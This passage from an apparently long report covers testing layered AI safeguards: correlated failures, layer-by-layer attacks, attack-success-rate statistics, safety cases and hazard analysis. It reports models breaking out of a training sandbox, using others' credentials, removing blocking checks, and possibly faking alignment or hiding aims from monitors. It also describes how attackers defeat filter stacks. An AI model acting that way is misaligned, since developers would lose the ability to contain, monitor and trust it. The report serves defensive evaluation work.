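$$0.1 \times 0.55^4 + 0.9 \times 0.05^4 \approx 0.009,$$

which is about 90 times the figure for independent layers. The hard requests might be in a rare language, or about a weapon so obscure that nobody thought to include it in any training data.

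In a 1980s experiment, Knight and Leveson had programmers separately write the same missile-defence program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have repeated the experiment with AI. Five coding agents, running on 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the original program, and these also had many failures in common. Buying models from several companies may therefore give less protection than it seems to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself.

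A system can also have more components than layers of protection. In Anthropic's two-step filter, the second classifier only checks requests that the first, which uses less compute, has flagged. An attacker who fools the first therefore gets past both, so they are two stages of one layer. If each stage independently missed 10 per cent of attacks, the pair would miss 19 per cent, whereas two filters that could each block a request would miss 1 per cent. Developers reduce this problem by setting a very low threshold for the first stage to flag a request. The two-step filter also refuses fewer innocent requests than separate filters would, since four filters that each wrongly refuse one innocent request in 1,000 could together refuse nearly four in 1,000.

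### Attackers look for the requests that beat every layer

All these probabilities apply to requests that arrive by chance. In the example above, an attacker who identifies the hard requests and sends only those gets past the same four layers about 9 per cent of the time ($0.55^4 \approx 0.09$), roughly 900 times the rate calculated by assuming that the layers fail independently.

An attacker may also be able to beat the layers one at a time. Suppose that one attempt in ten beats each layer. Someone guessing at random would need about 10,000 attempts to beat four independent layers at once. An attacker who can tell which layers they have beaten, and can keep the part of the request that worked, needs about ten attempts per layer, or 40 in total. Schneier's attack trees similarly add the costs of the steps under an AND branch, where an attacker must complete every step, instead of multiplying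 them. If one trick beats two of the layers, the attacker needs even fewer attempts. A developer can make this layer-by-layer attack harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request.

The rule assumes that beating one layer doesn't make the next one harder to beat. Sometimes it does, which is the best argument for using layers against a determined attacker. A request disguised well enough to get past a filter may also be harder for the main model to interpret, so the model gives a poor answer, as happened with some attacks on Anthropic's earlier filter. Layers with this effect are worth more than layers that all respond to the same features of a request.

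### Seven techniques and seven conditions in which they might fail

Dung and Mai asked how far the failures of alignment techniques overlap, and they believe they were the first to give the question dedicated treatment. They compared seven techniques that developers use, or might use, to train or alter a model so that it doesn't cause harm:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.
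- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) uses another model's ratings, based on written rules.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* trains a capable model on the imperfect guidance of a weaker supervisor.
- *AI debate* trains models to argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- *Representation engineering*, the approach Hendrycks favours, adjusts patterns in a model's activations.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.
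- *Iterated amplification* has a person divide a hard task among AI helpers, and then trains a stronger model on the result.

They then considered seven conditions that might defeat a technique: the technique is too expensive, or reduces performance too much, for developers to use it; AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps; a model starts faking good behaviour early in training; AI systems collude; training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly (*emergent misalignment*); judging work isn't much easier than doing it; or a model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way.

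The table follows their written explanations. "Fails" means a non-negligible chance of failure in that condition, and "holds" means they see no particular reason to expect failure.

| Technique | Cost | Extreme or sudden progress | Early faking | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard judging | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
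| RLAIF | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| AI debate | Unclear | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Representation engineering | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | Fails | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails |

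The first three techniques require few resources and fail in nearly the same conditions. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and RLHF differs only in that it is safe from collusion, because people give the ratings. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the standard training process that all three use and to their shared assumption that judging a task is easier than doing it. They conclude that relying on these three alone is very risky. An experiment they cite supports this conclusion. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that a backdoor in a language model survived RLHF, further training on helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, even when these were combined.

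Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate might expose faked good behaviour that representation engineering might miss, and representation engineering works in four conditions where debate fails. Dangerous generalisation could still make both fail. Dung and Mai call it a key failure mode of representation engineering, because the method might train a model to deceive more effectively, though at one point they write as if the method avoided this problem too.

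By the same count, representation engineering and Scientist AI have no failure condition in common. But two techniques can't be combined if nobody will fund one of them. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have strong reasons not to use it, though they suggest that publicly funded projects might. It is also unknown how well the more unusual techniques would combine with standard training.

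The table records Dung and Mai's judgement, and they describe it as exploratory and not exhaustive. Several entries concern techniques that nobody has used on a leading model, so there are no failures to count. The marks also don't show how likely each failure is. Two techniques that can each fail when a model fakes good behaviour might fail on different models, or one might fail a hundred times as often as the other. It would therefore be a mistake to use a count of the marks as $\beta$ in the formula.

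They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which are promising to combine with these techniques because they work so differently. The table is most useful as a list of experiments. For instance, someone could train a model to fake good behaviour, then test which of the seven techniques correct it and whether they fail on the same copies.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes four layers of protection that the company combines for its own models: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Sandboxing limits what the model can reach, blocking safeguards stop particular actions or answers, and monitoring is meant to alert people in time to step in.

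OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages. During training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring. Since the Hugging Face incident, it has kept models in training off the live internet, behind restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once a model is in use, it needs more access to be useful, so OpenAI depends more on alignment and system-level controls. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post, employees can let internal models use the wider internet, Slack, code and the company's own infrastructure.

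The change is hard to avoid, since a model that can't access anything is of little use. But it means OpenAI depends most on alignment where a mistake could do the most damage. Evidence from the earlier stages only partly helps. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that blocking safeguards limit what the company can learn about how a model would act without them.

Some of the four layers could also fail together. OpenAI explains that monitoring works better when a model writes down its intentions, such as a plan to cheat. A model that had learned to hide a bad aim might pass the alignment tests and also leave the monitors little to read. Sandboxing is useful alongside both because it doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but a model that is good enough at hacking might get through all of the sandbox's barriers. On 20 September, a model in training used a faulty network setting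 to get limited internet access, and IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

The number four depends partly on how the layers are presented. In August OpenAI had described three protections, which Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* lists as monitoring, alignment and security. Reorganising the list doesn't make a system safer, so the number of layers in a company's description isn't a reliable value for $n$ in the formula.

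Comparing what each layer needs in order to work is more useful. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends that layers rest on partly independent observations (the evidence a layer uses), models and authority (its power to act). OpenAI's new "Control Room" is an example of independent authority. IT之家 reports that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that it does this from the infrastructure that runs the models, without relying on each project to build its own off switch.

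The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the stop order. In August, according to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI designed its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. An agent could then have half an hour, plus however long people took to decide, before the order was given. OpenAI may have improved on that since, but a tester should time the whole sequence from the first bad action to the last.

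### A procedure for testing the whole stack

Suppose the company with the weapons probe now has three layers: refusal training, the probe and an output classifier. It also closes accounts after repeated flags, but the testers don't test this until the full attack because it depends on a user's history.

Testers first test each layer alone by having every layer record a verdict on every request without blocking anything. Ordinary logs don't work for this because a request that the first layer blocks never reaches the others. The testers also need a copy of the model without refusal training, so that the output classifier has a harmful answer to classify even where the normal model would have refused.

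Next they remove each layer in turn. Here are invented results for 2,000 attack requests.

| Layers in use | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| Any one layer alone | 200 |
| All three | 30 |
| Without refusal training | 34 |
| Without the probe | 60 |
| Without the output classifier | 120 |

If the layers failed independently, about two requests would get past all three. Thirty did, which is far too many to be chance, and the common-cause formula gives a $\beta$ of about 0.14. The three layers look equally good alone, but removing the output classifier lets through four times as many attacks, while removing refusal training barely changes the number. The probe and refusal training share the most failures, 120, plausibly because the probe reads the activations of the same model that is failing to refuse.

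The company shouldn't drop refusal training on this evidence. It may be what stops ordinary users who never attempt an attack, and it is the only one of the three layers that would remain in the model if somebody stole the weights. Removing one layer at a time can also mislead testers, because two layers that do the same job will each look unnecessary while the other is present. Four layers have only 16 combinations, so testers can usually try them all.

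A fixed set of requests is enough to find large overlaps, but like any benchmark it leaves out attackers who adapt. The third test is therefore an adaptive attack on the complete product by people who know how the layers work and fit together. Separate attacks on each layer can't replace this test, because they don't show whether an attack that beats the probe would alert the output classifier or beat it too. The testers use the real settings, including the rule for closing accounts, and record which layer stopped each attempt. They should then repeat the attack with one layer switched off, because attackers change their methods when the defences change, and the logs from the first attack don't show what they would do without that layer.

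The same approach works when the model is the adversary. OpenAI uses AI auditors that alter a task, watch how a model responds and try again until it misbehaves. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. Once an auditor has found a way to make the alignment layer fail, testers can see whether the remaining layers detect and contain the misbehaviour, without waiting for the model to misbehave by itself, which could take months.

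The last step is to search for common causes of failure. Testers look at the requests that got past every layer and guess what feature those requests share. They then write new requests with and without that feature and compare the results. They can also start before any failure occurs, by looking at what the layers have in common.

| What the layers share | How they might fail together | A test |
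|---|---|---|
| A base model | The main model and the filters misread the same unusual wording | Replace one filter with a version built on another developer's model and count the joint failures |
| Training data or written rules | Nobody included a certain weapon, so no layer recognises it | Ask outside experts to write requests without seeing the rules |
| Evidence | Several monitors rely on the model's written reasoning | Hide the reasoning from them and see which still notice planted misbehaviour |
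| Infrastructure | One outage or stolen account disables the filters and the logs | Disable the shared part in a copy of the system and check whether it refuses requests or lets them all through |

The first test may be disappointing if models from different developers make the same mistakes, as the programming experiment suggests. A company may do better with a different kind of protection than with another filter. The Frontier Model Forum's report on protections for advanced models covers limits on what a model can do, training for better behaviour, detection and intervention, access controls, and measures in the wider world. Checking the identity of customers who want advanced chemistry help, for example, doesn't depend on a model understanding the request, so strange wording won't defeat it. It has other weaknesses, such as forged documents.

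Testers can also share a blind spot. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that if one model writes, defends and tests the same software, it will tend to overlook the same flaws in all three roles. OpenAI's models are realistic stand-ins for the models its sandboxes are meant to contain when they try to break out, but a newer model or a human hacker might find an opening that they all miss.

### Results from layered systems

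Developers have widely adopted the layered approach. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how they combine safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release, and concludes that this strengthens protection against misuse. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* shows that the next full edition illustrates the approach with slices of Swiss cheese.

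That edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February. It reports progress in building systems with several effective layers, and more research on models that combine safety training with filters and other monitors. It also reports that attackers still succeed at a high rate. These findings are compatible because a system can become much harder to break and still fail against a persistent attacker. The report adds that progress on worst-case robustness has been slow, and that some safeguards have stronger evidence of real-world effectiveness than others.

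It also describes fundamental limits to protecting models whose weights are public. As with the weapons probe, anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the layers of protection around the model and fine-tune away the rest, so four layers may amount to one weak one.

Later results from individual companies look better. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a defence against people who try to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its output. The defence combines model training, classifiers, API restrictions, and investigations of coordinated attempts. In OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker that adapted to the defences tried to recover the model's private reasoning. Its average success rate was 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones.

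This is a very large improvement on the right kind of test, although the company ran it on its own product. The comparison changes the model and several protections at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. If one new classifier accounts for nearly all the improvement, an attacker who beats that classifier might get most of the old 54 per cent back. Running the same attack with each protection switched off in turn would measure each one's contribution.

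## Measuring results and deciding what they support

OpenAI's figure of 0.2 per cent is an *attack success rate*, the most common way to report a red-team result. It could mean that one attempt in 500 succeeds, so a patient attacker would probably get through eventually. It could also mean that attackers achieved only one of 500 goals after hundreds of attempts at each, which would be a much better result for the defence.

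### What the percentage counts

Despite its name, the rate usually counts goals and not attacks, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A goal is something the attacker wants from the model, such as help with a phishing website, and testers may try for it once or hundreds of times. With $n$ goals and $k$ attempts at each, the rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j \le k} J(r_{ij}),$$

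where $r_{ij}$ is the model's response to attempt $j$ at goal $i$, and $J$ is a judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The testers choose the goals, the number of attempts and the judge, and each choice can change the result completely.

Some of the goals may be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large published comparison of jailbreaks, and one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten of the requests were about political activities. Answering them would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Yet the original study reported a success rate of over 80 per cent in this category and presented it as a failure of OpenAI's models to follow that policy.

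The number of attempts matters even more. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 392 attempts have a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one success. In tests of a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation, its developers made that many attempts per goal, taking eight answers at each of 49 model settings, and judged only the most promising one. For a rival method, they took a single answer per goal. They reported success rates of 89 per cent for their method and 31 per cent for the rival, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

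They also tested whether repeating a request works without a jailbreak. They sent each of the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83 per cent of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as harmful. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88 per cent on this model, and most had scored below 60 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two studies used slightly different judges. Still, anyone who claims that a complicated jailbreak works should first show that it beats sending the plain request 50 times.

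Judges also follow different rules. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts any answer to a harmful request as a failure, even if it leaves out the harmful details. The judge in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) counts a response as safe if it is too vague to help. The same cautious, general answer would therefore raise the attack success rate in the first study and lower it in the second. The first rule is a reasonable precaution for a developer, but the second is closer to what an attacker cares about.

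Even an agreed rule leaves room for error. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, a judge who recognises a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of failures will report on average

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose attacks really succeed half the time against each of two models. On the first model's answers, the judge has $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$, which gives a measured success rate of 46 per cent. On the second model's answers, it has $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, which gives 60 per cent. The second model looks much less safe, although attacks succeed equally often against both and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case from practice, in which researchers' judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe responses as harmful but rarely made this error with other models.

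A judge may also count an attack as successful when the answer is useless to the attacker. Common judges sometimes accept invented information as a success, and jailbreaks that work by confusing the model may produce more of it. For the weapons chatbot, only someone who knows the chemistry can tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one that is stated confidently.

### Comparing one rate with another

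Rates from two studies are comparable only if both measured the same thing and measured it accurately. Papers often leave out the details readers need to check this. Readers need to know the model's settings as well as its name, because settings can change the success rate. Cisco, which sells security products, tested Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and on, using the same prompts and testing software. Attacks over several messages succeeded 88.30 per cent of the time with reasoning off and 43.47 per cent with it on.

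The usual tests may also be too small to confirm a real improvement when the harm rate is already low. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that testers would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. AdvBench, a popular benchmark with 520 prompts, would have only a 23 per cent chance of detecting it.

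Comparisons between two systems are most useful when one team tests both with the same goals, number of attempts and judge, and checks the judge's errors on each system separately. Testers who only want to show that a weakness exists don't need these controls, because a single success is enough.

### When 300 attempts all fail

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get weapons help from the company's chatbot, and all of them fail. If each attempt had an independent chance $p$ of success, 300 failures in a row would have probability $(1-p)^{300}$. The usual upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5 per cent:

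$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. They can roughly estimate this limit for other sample sizes by dividing 3 by the number of attempts.

The result is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, the chatbot would survive 300 attempts 74 per cent of the time. But an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

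$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

The limit also applies only to attempts of the kind the testers sampled. If all 300 were single messages in English, it doesn't cover long conversations or messages in Welsh. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmark prompts could still resemble real attacks, but nobody has published a large collection of those for comparison.

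Similar attempts also provide less evidence. If the 300 attempts are 30 ideas with ten rewordings each, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, the correction used earlier for the Hugging Face agents makes them equivalent to about 158 independent attempts. The upper limit then rises to roughly 1.9 per cent. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the groups directly.

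Reports often don't make clear what they are counting. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so a reader can't calculate how often a user would receive one.

### Cost, severity and what the attacker gains

An attacker with a budget cares more about the average cost of a success than about the success rate. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, that average is $c/p$. The table compares three hypothetical attacks on the weapons chatbot.

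| Attack | Success per attempt | Cost per attempt | Average cost of a success | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy old jailbreaks | 1% | \$0.50 | \$50 | Facts from the first page of a web search |
| Run an automated search | 10% | \$20 | \$200 | Correct instructions for some steps |
| Hire an expert to talk the model round | 50% | \$400 | \$800 | Correct instructions for every step |

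The expert is the greatest threat when attacks are ranked by success rate, and the copied jailbreaks hardly matter. Ranking by cost reverses the order. The last column changes the assessment again, because the cheapest attack gives the attacker nothing new. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for cost in jailbreaks that work by repeated attempts. Any such estimate goes out of date when attackers find better methods, as do the expert hours that the UK AI Security Institute reports.

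The formula also assumes that attackers know when they have succeeded. Someone looking for a stolen password can test each answer by trying to log in, but an amateur who wants a weapon may be unable to tell the one correct answer from 20 wrong ones. The cost of the attack then includes the failed experiments, which could be much more expensive than the queries.

Results should be reported separately by severity because an average can hide the worst cases. A chatbot that gives 20 rude jokes in 1,000 attempts has a higher attack success rate than one that gives a single complete recipe for a nerve agent in the same number of attempts. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers who study how AI affects users, recommends including cases of differing severity and reporting results for each level. The same approach would suit tests of misuse.

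The UK AI Security Institute worked with police and policy experts to design tests of how much AI models help with romance scams, chief executive impersonation and identity theft. Testers split each crime into a series of innocent-looking questions and graded how much practical help the answers gave beyond a standard web search. Current models gave minimal help with complex crimes. Open models fine-tuned to remove their safeguards gave substantially more, and splitting up the requests also increased the help.

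Comparing a model with web search can still miss the hardest part of a crime. Epoch AI, a research organisation, argues that existing tests of biological risk don't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make bioweapons, partly because the tests may not capture the practical difficulties of laboratory work. To measure how much a model helps with those difficulties, researchers would probably need studies in which people do physical work with and without it. Epoch AI still thinks Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions before such evidence existed, because the risk was plausible.

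### One message or a whole conversation

Most safety tests have judged one response at a time, according to the reviews cited in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024). In November 2026, *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* reported that most tests of how models respond to people in distress still used a single message.

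Anthropic criticised this practice in a paper published on 13 November 2026. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's warning that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard describes one of the paper's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question might seem harmless on its own, but the whole conversation can reveal the plan.

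Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and react to each reply, so the conversation can go differently every time. A conversation counts as a failure if any reply in it is inappropriate. This rule is sensible, but it makes longer conversations more likely to fail. If each reply had an independent 2 per cent chance of being inappropriate, a five-reply conversation would fail about 10 per cent of the time and a 15-reply conversation about 26 per cent. So multi-turn results from different studies are comparable only if the conversations are about equally long.

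Evaluations that use longer tests usually include fewer of them. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance suggests at least 1,000 items for simple single-message tests but only 100 for complex conversations. If no failures occur, the upper limits on the failure rate are 0.3 and 3 per cent respectively. *Beam Model Technical Report* uses 40 multi-turn conversations for each type of harm, so even a perfect score would leave an upper limit of about 7 per cent. Conversations are still the better test for many harms, because single-message tests don't measure gradual persuasion, however precise their results. Cisco (2026) found that even the least vulnerable model in its comparison, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, failed in 7.89 per cent of multi-turn attacks.

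The November paper also criticises refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test of refusals while giving no support to someone in danger. Anthropic wants tests to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. It also wants human experts to check automated judges, which may, for example, pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning.

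### How much a clean test can prove

Kaur uses the zero-failure calculation to work out which claims a test can support. The method compares two possibilities: that a model's harm rate is some unacceptable value $p$, or that it is half that. After $n$ independent attempts without a failure, the odds in favour of the unacceptable rate are multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

With AdvBench's 520 prompts and a $p$ of 1 per cent, the multiplier is about 0.07, so a person who started with even odds would now think the lower rate about 14 times as likely as the higher one. With a $p$ of 0.1 per cent, the multiplier is 0.77, so the test barely changes the odds.

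| Aim of the test | Attempts needed if $p$ = 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the unacceptable rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Less than a 5% chance that a model with rate $p$ passes | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur uses 100,000 independent attempts as an illustrative practical limit, and every figure in the last column exceeds it. Existing benchmarks are therefore large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A company can choose the row based on how much worse an unsafe release would be than an unnecessary delay. If it considers the release 100 times worse and starts with even odds, it needs the last row.

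Surprisingly, Kaur shows that with 520 prompts and an unacceptable failure rate $p$ of 1 per cent, a clean test is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. One failure would even count in the model's favour, since about five would be expected at that rate. This makes sense for rude jokes but much less for weapons help, where a rate of half of 1 per cent would also be unacceptable and one correct answer might be enough to cause harm. Kaur partly deals with this by treating a reproduced failure as proof that the model *can* produce the harmful output, which no number of clean tests can disprove.

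Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts, but testers have to count the trials correctly. An expert who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has completed one trial. Suppose such a campaign beats 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If it fails against the model being tested, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine ($0.1/0.9$). Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. If the campaign instead beats 85 per cent of safe models, a failure lowers the odds only by a factor of 1.5.

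To estimate the 90 per cent, testers must run the same campaign against a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the result. The other figure is harder to estimate because someone must first decide which models are safe. The UK institute's experts have eventually beaten every system they tested, so recording only success or failure would barely distinguish those systems. The time and money each attack took would be more informative, but Kaur's yes-or-no trials leave them out. The method is most useful for deciding how much to trust a clean benchmark score.

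### Claims that something is absent

Governments increasingly want evidence about properties that a success rate doesn't measure. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. They argue that many now call for evidence that a model has no hidden aims, shows no early signs of escaping control and has only limited ability to cause a catastrophe. They use *audit gap* to mean the difference between the access needed to check such claims and the access outside evaluators have.

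California's SB-53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk from an earlier bill, which the governor had vetoed, but dropped that bill's requirements for outside safety checks and a way to shut models down. The EU's AI Act requires human overseers to "correctly interpret" a system's output but doesn't specify how anyone should check this. A company could apparently comply by providing a saliency map, even if the map shows little about how the model works.

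The paper's central argument is that a model that hides an aim during testing leaves the same record as a model with no such aim. This is correct if the hiding always works. Suppose instead that a model with a hidden aim would reveal it in a share $q$ of tests, and that other models never appear to have one. A clean test then multiplies the odds of a hidden aim by $1 - q$. With $q = 0$ the test provides no evidence, but with $q = 0.3$ it reduces the odds by 30 per cent. Repeating the test may add little, because a model that has recognised one test will probably recognise the next. Behavioural tests can therefore provide weak evidence. The main difficulty is that nobody knows $q$ for natural flaws, and auditing games estimate it only for planted ones.

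Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which developers would supply three kinds of internal evidence about a behaviour: a probe that predicts it, an experiment that disables the parts of the model responsible for it, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside evaluator would try to reproduce all three inside secure hardware and publish the result whether or not the attempt succeeded.

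The trial would not test the claims that worry them most. It covers only claims with a condition that evaluators can check. Their example, that a model refuses requests for detailed help with bioweapons, is one a red team can already test. The claim that a model has no hidden aim would be out of scope unless somebody found a checkable version of it. To support interpretability tools, they also cite the human teams that found a hidden objective, although those teams relied heavily on the training data.

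They acknowledge that internal evidence could be reproducible but misleading, and call this the strongest objection to their plan. If the trial failed, they would want governments to narrow the claims developers must prove. That seems like good advice whatever the trial shows. Their account of the law is less certain because they checked only four of the 21 texts against the originals.

For the weapons chatbot, the two papers together suggest the following limits.

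| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| This attack works on this version | One success that others can reproduce |
| Attempts of this kind succeed less than 1% of the time | About 300 independent attempts with no success |
| The new version is safer than the old one | The same test on both, with thousands of attempts if the rates are low |
| An amateur with \$1,000 is unlikely to get useful help | Several separate campaigns within that budget, which also succeed against a model known to be weak |
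| Nobody can get weapons help from the chatbot | No feasible number of failed attacks |
| The model has no hidden aim | No behavioural test alone, and no current interpretability tool |

### Building a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has to show how the test results support the decision. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, especially for biological risks.

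*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which concerns rules for groups of AI agents, gives a template with five parts: the hazard, the claims, the evidence, the *defeaters* (facts that would undermine the argument) and the monitoring required after release. Developers set acceptable failure rates in advance and approve only rules that test below them. When the model, prompt, resources or rules change, developers can reuse the procedure but have to repeat the tests, because the old results don't carry over.

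The company with the weapons chatbot could start with a rough estimate of the harm it might add each year:

$$\text{expected successes} = N \times b \times d.$$

Here $N$ is the number of people who seriously try to get help each year, $b$ is the chance that one of them gets past the safeguards and obtains useful answers, and $d$ is the chance that those answers turn a failed project into a successful one. With invented values of 50 people, 2 per cent and 5 per cent, the result is 0.05 successes a year, or one every 20 years. Red-teaming mainly helps the company estimate $b$. Its estimates of $N$ and $d$ have to come from records of misuse, experts and studies of what people can do with a model's help.

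The calculation also shows which defeaters matter. If somebody posts a working jailbreak online, $b$ might jump to 50 per cent and the expected rate of successes to 1.25 a year until the company fixes it. If this happens once a year, the expected total for the year rises from 0.05 to about 0.15 if the fix takes a month, or about 0.07 if it takes a week. The safety case therefore needs evidence of how quickly the company finds and closes jailbreaks as well as how hard they are to discover. One of Anthropic's risk reports covers both the availability of universal jailbreaks and the company's response to them, as part of a much longer assessment.

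Even 0.05 may be too high when a success could kill thousands of people, and no one can use the formula to decide what is acceptable. The company should say who decided what was acceptable and give a range for each number. If the answer changes from safe to unsafe within those ranges, better evidence about $N$ or $d$ may be more useful than more red-teaming.

An outside reviewer can then challenge individual steps. METR (2026) did this with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic overall but had less confidence in the alignment tests, partly because the model might have recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. It recommended deeper investigation of models' ability to recognise tests and of disguised misaligned reasoning.

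Claims about unknown flaws are harder to repair in this way. Anthropic concluded that its Mythos Preview model probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, but it was only "moderately confident". Redwood Research argues that neither capability tests nor auditing games strongly support such conclusions. A developer that can't support the claim could still argue for a more limited release, in which a hidden flaw would do less damage.

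## Where security methods fit AI safety poorly

Security methods work best when somebody is attacking the system, when the system behaves the same way in testing as in use, and when everyone agrees on what counts as a break-in. It also helps if engineers can fix the flaws testers find. These conditions often don't hold for AI systems, so evaluators who borrow the methods have to adapt them.

### Harms that need no attacker

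Threat modelling helps protect a system from its surroundings by looking for people who want to attack or misuse it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that this makes it a poor way to find the harms an AI system causes to its surroundings by itself, which safety work aims to prevent.

One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that examines photographs for skin cancer. If its training data included too few people with darker skin, it may classify a tumour on such a patient as harmless. An engineer who checked the program against the six STRIDE threats could find nothing wrong, because nobody has faked an identity, altered data, denied taking an action, leaked information, stopped the service or gained extra rights.

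An average score could hide the problem too. Suppose 95 per cent of the cancers in the test photographs are on pale skin, and the program catches 96 per cent of those but only 60 per cent of the others. It still catches about 94 per cent overall.

Khlaaf recommends starting with a *hazard analysis*. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not anyone intends the harm. For each hazard, analysts record the source, the trigger, the people involved and the possible effects. They rate its severity and likelihood on scales adapted from a US military standard, then add protections and rate it again until no unacceptable risk remains. Khlaaf's template lists the skin-cancer hazard as "critical" in severity and "probable" in likelihood. A threat is one kind of hazard, so a threat model is the part of this analysis that deals with attackers.

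Security engineers can correctly reply that a threat model doesn't have to include an attacker, as in CSET's example of a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but a threat model without an attacker is really a hazard analysis. A better reply is that an analyst who forgets about attackers will underrate failures with rare triggers. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate likelihoods for machine learning, where engineers lack the failure records they have for hardware.

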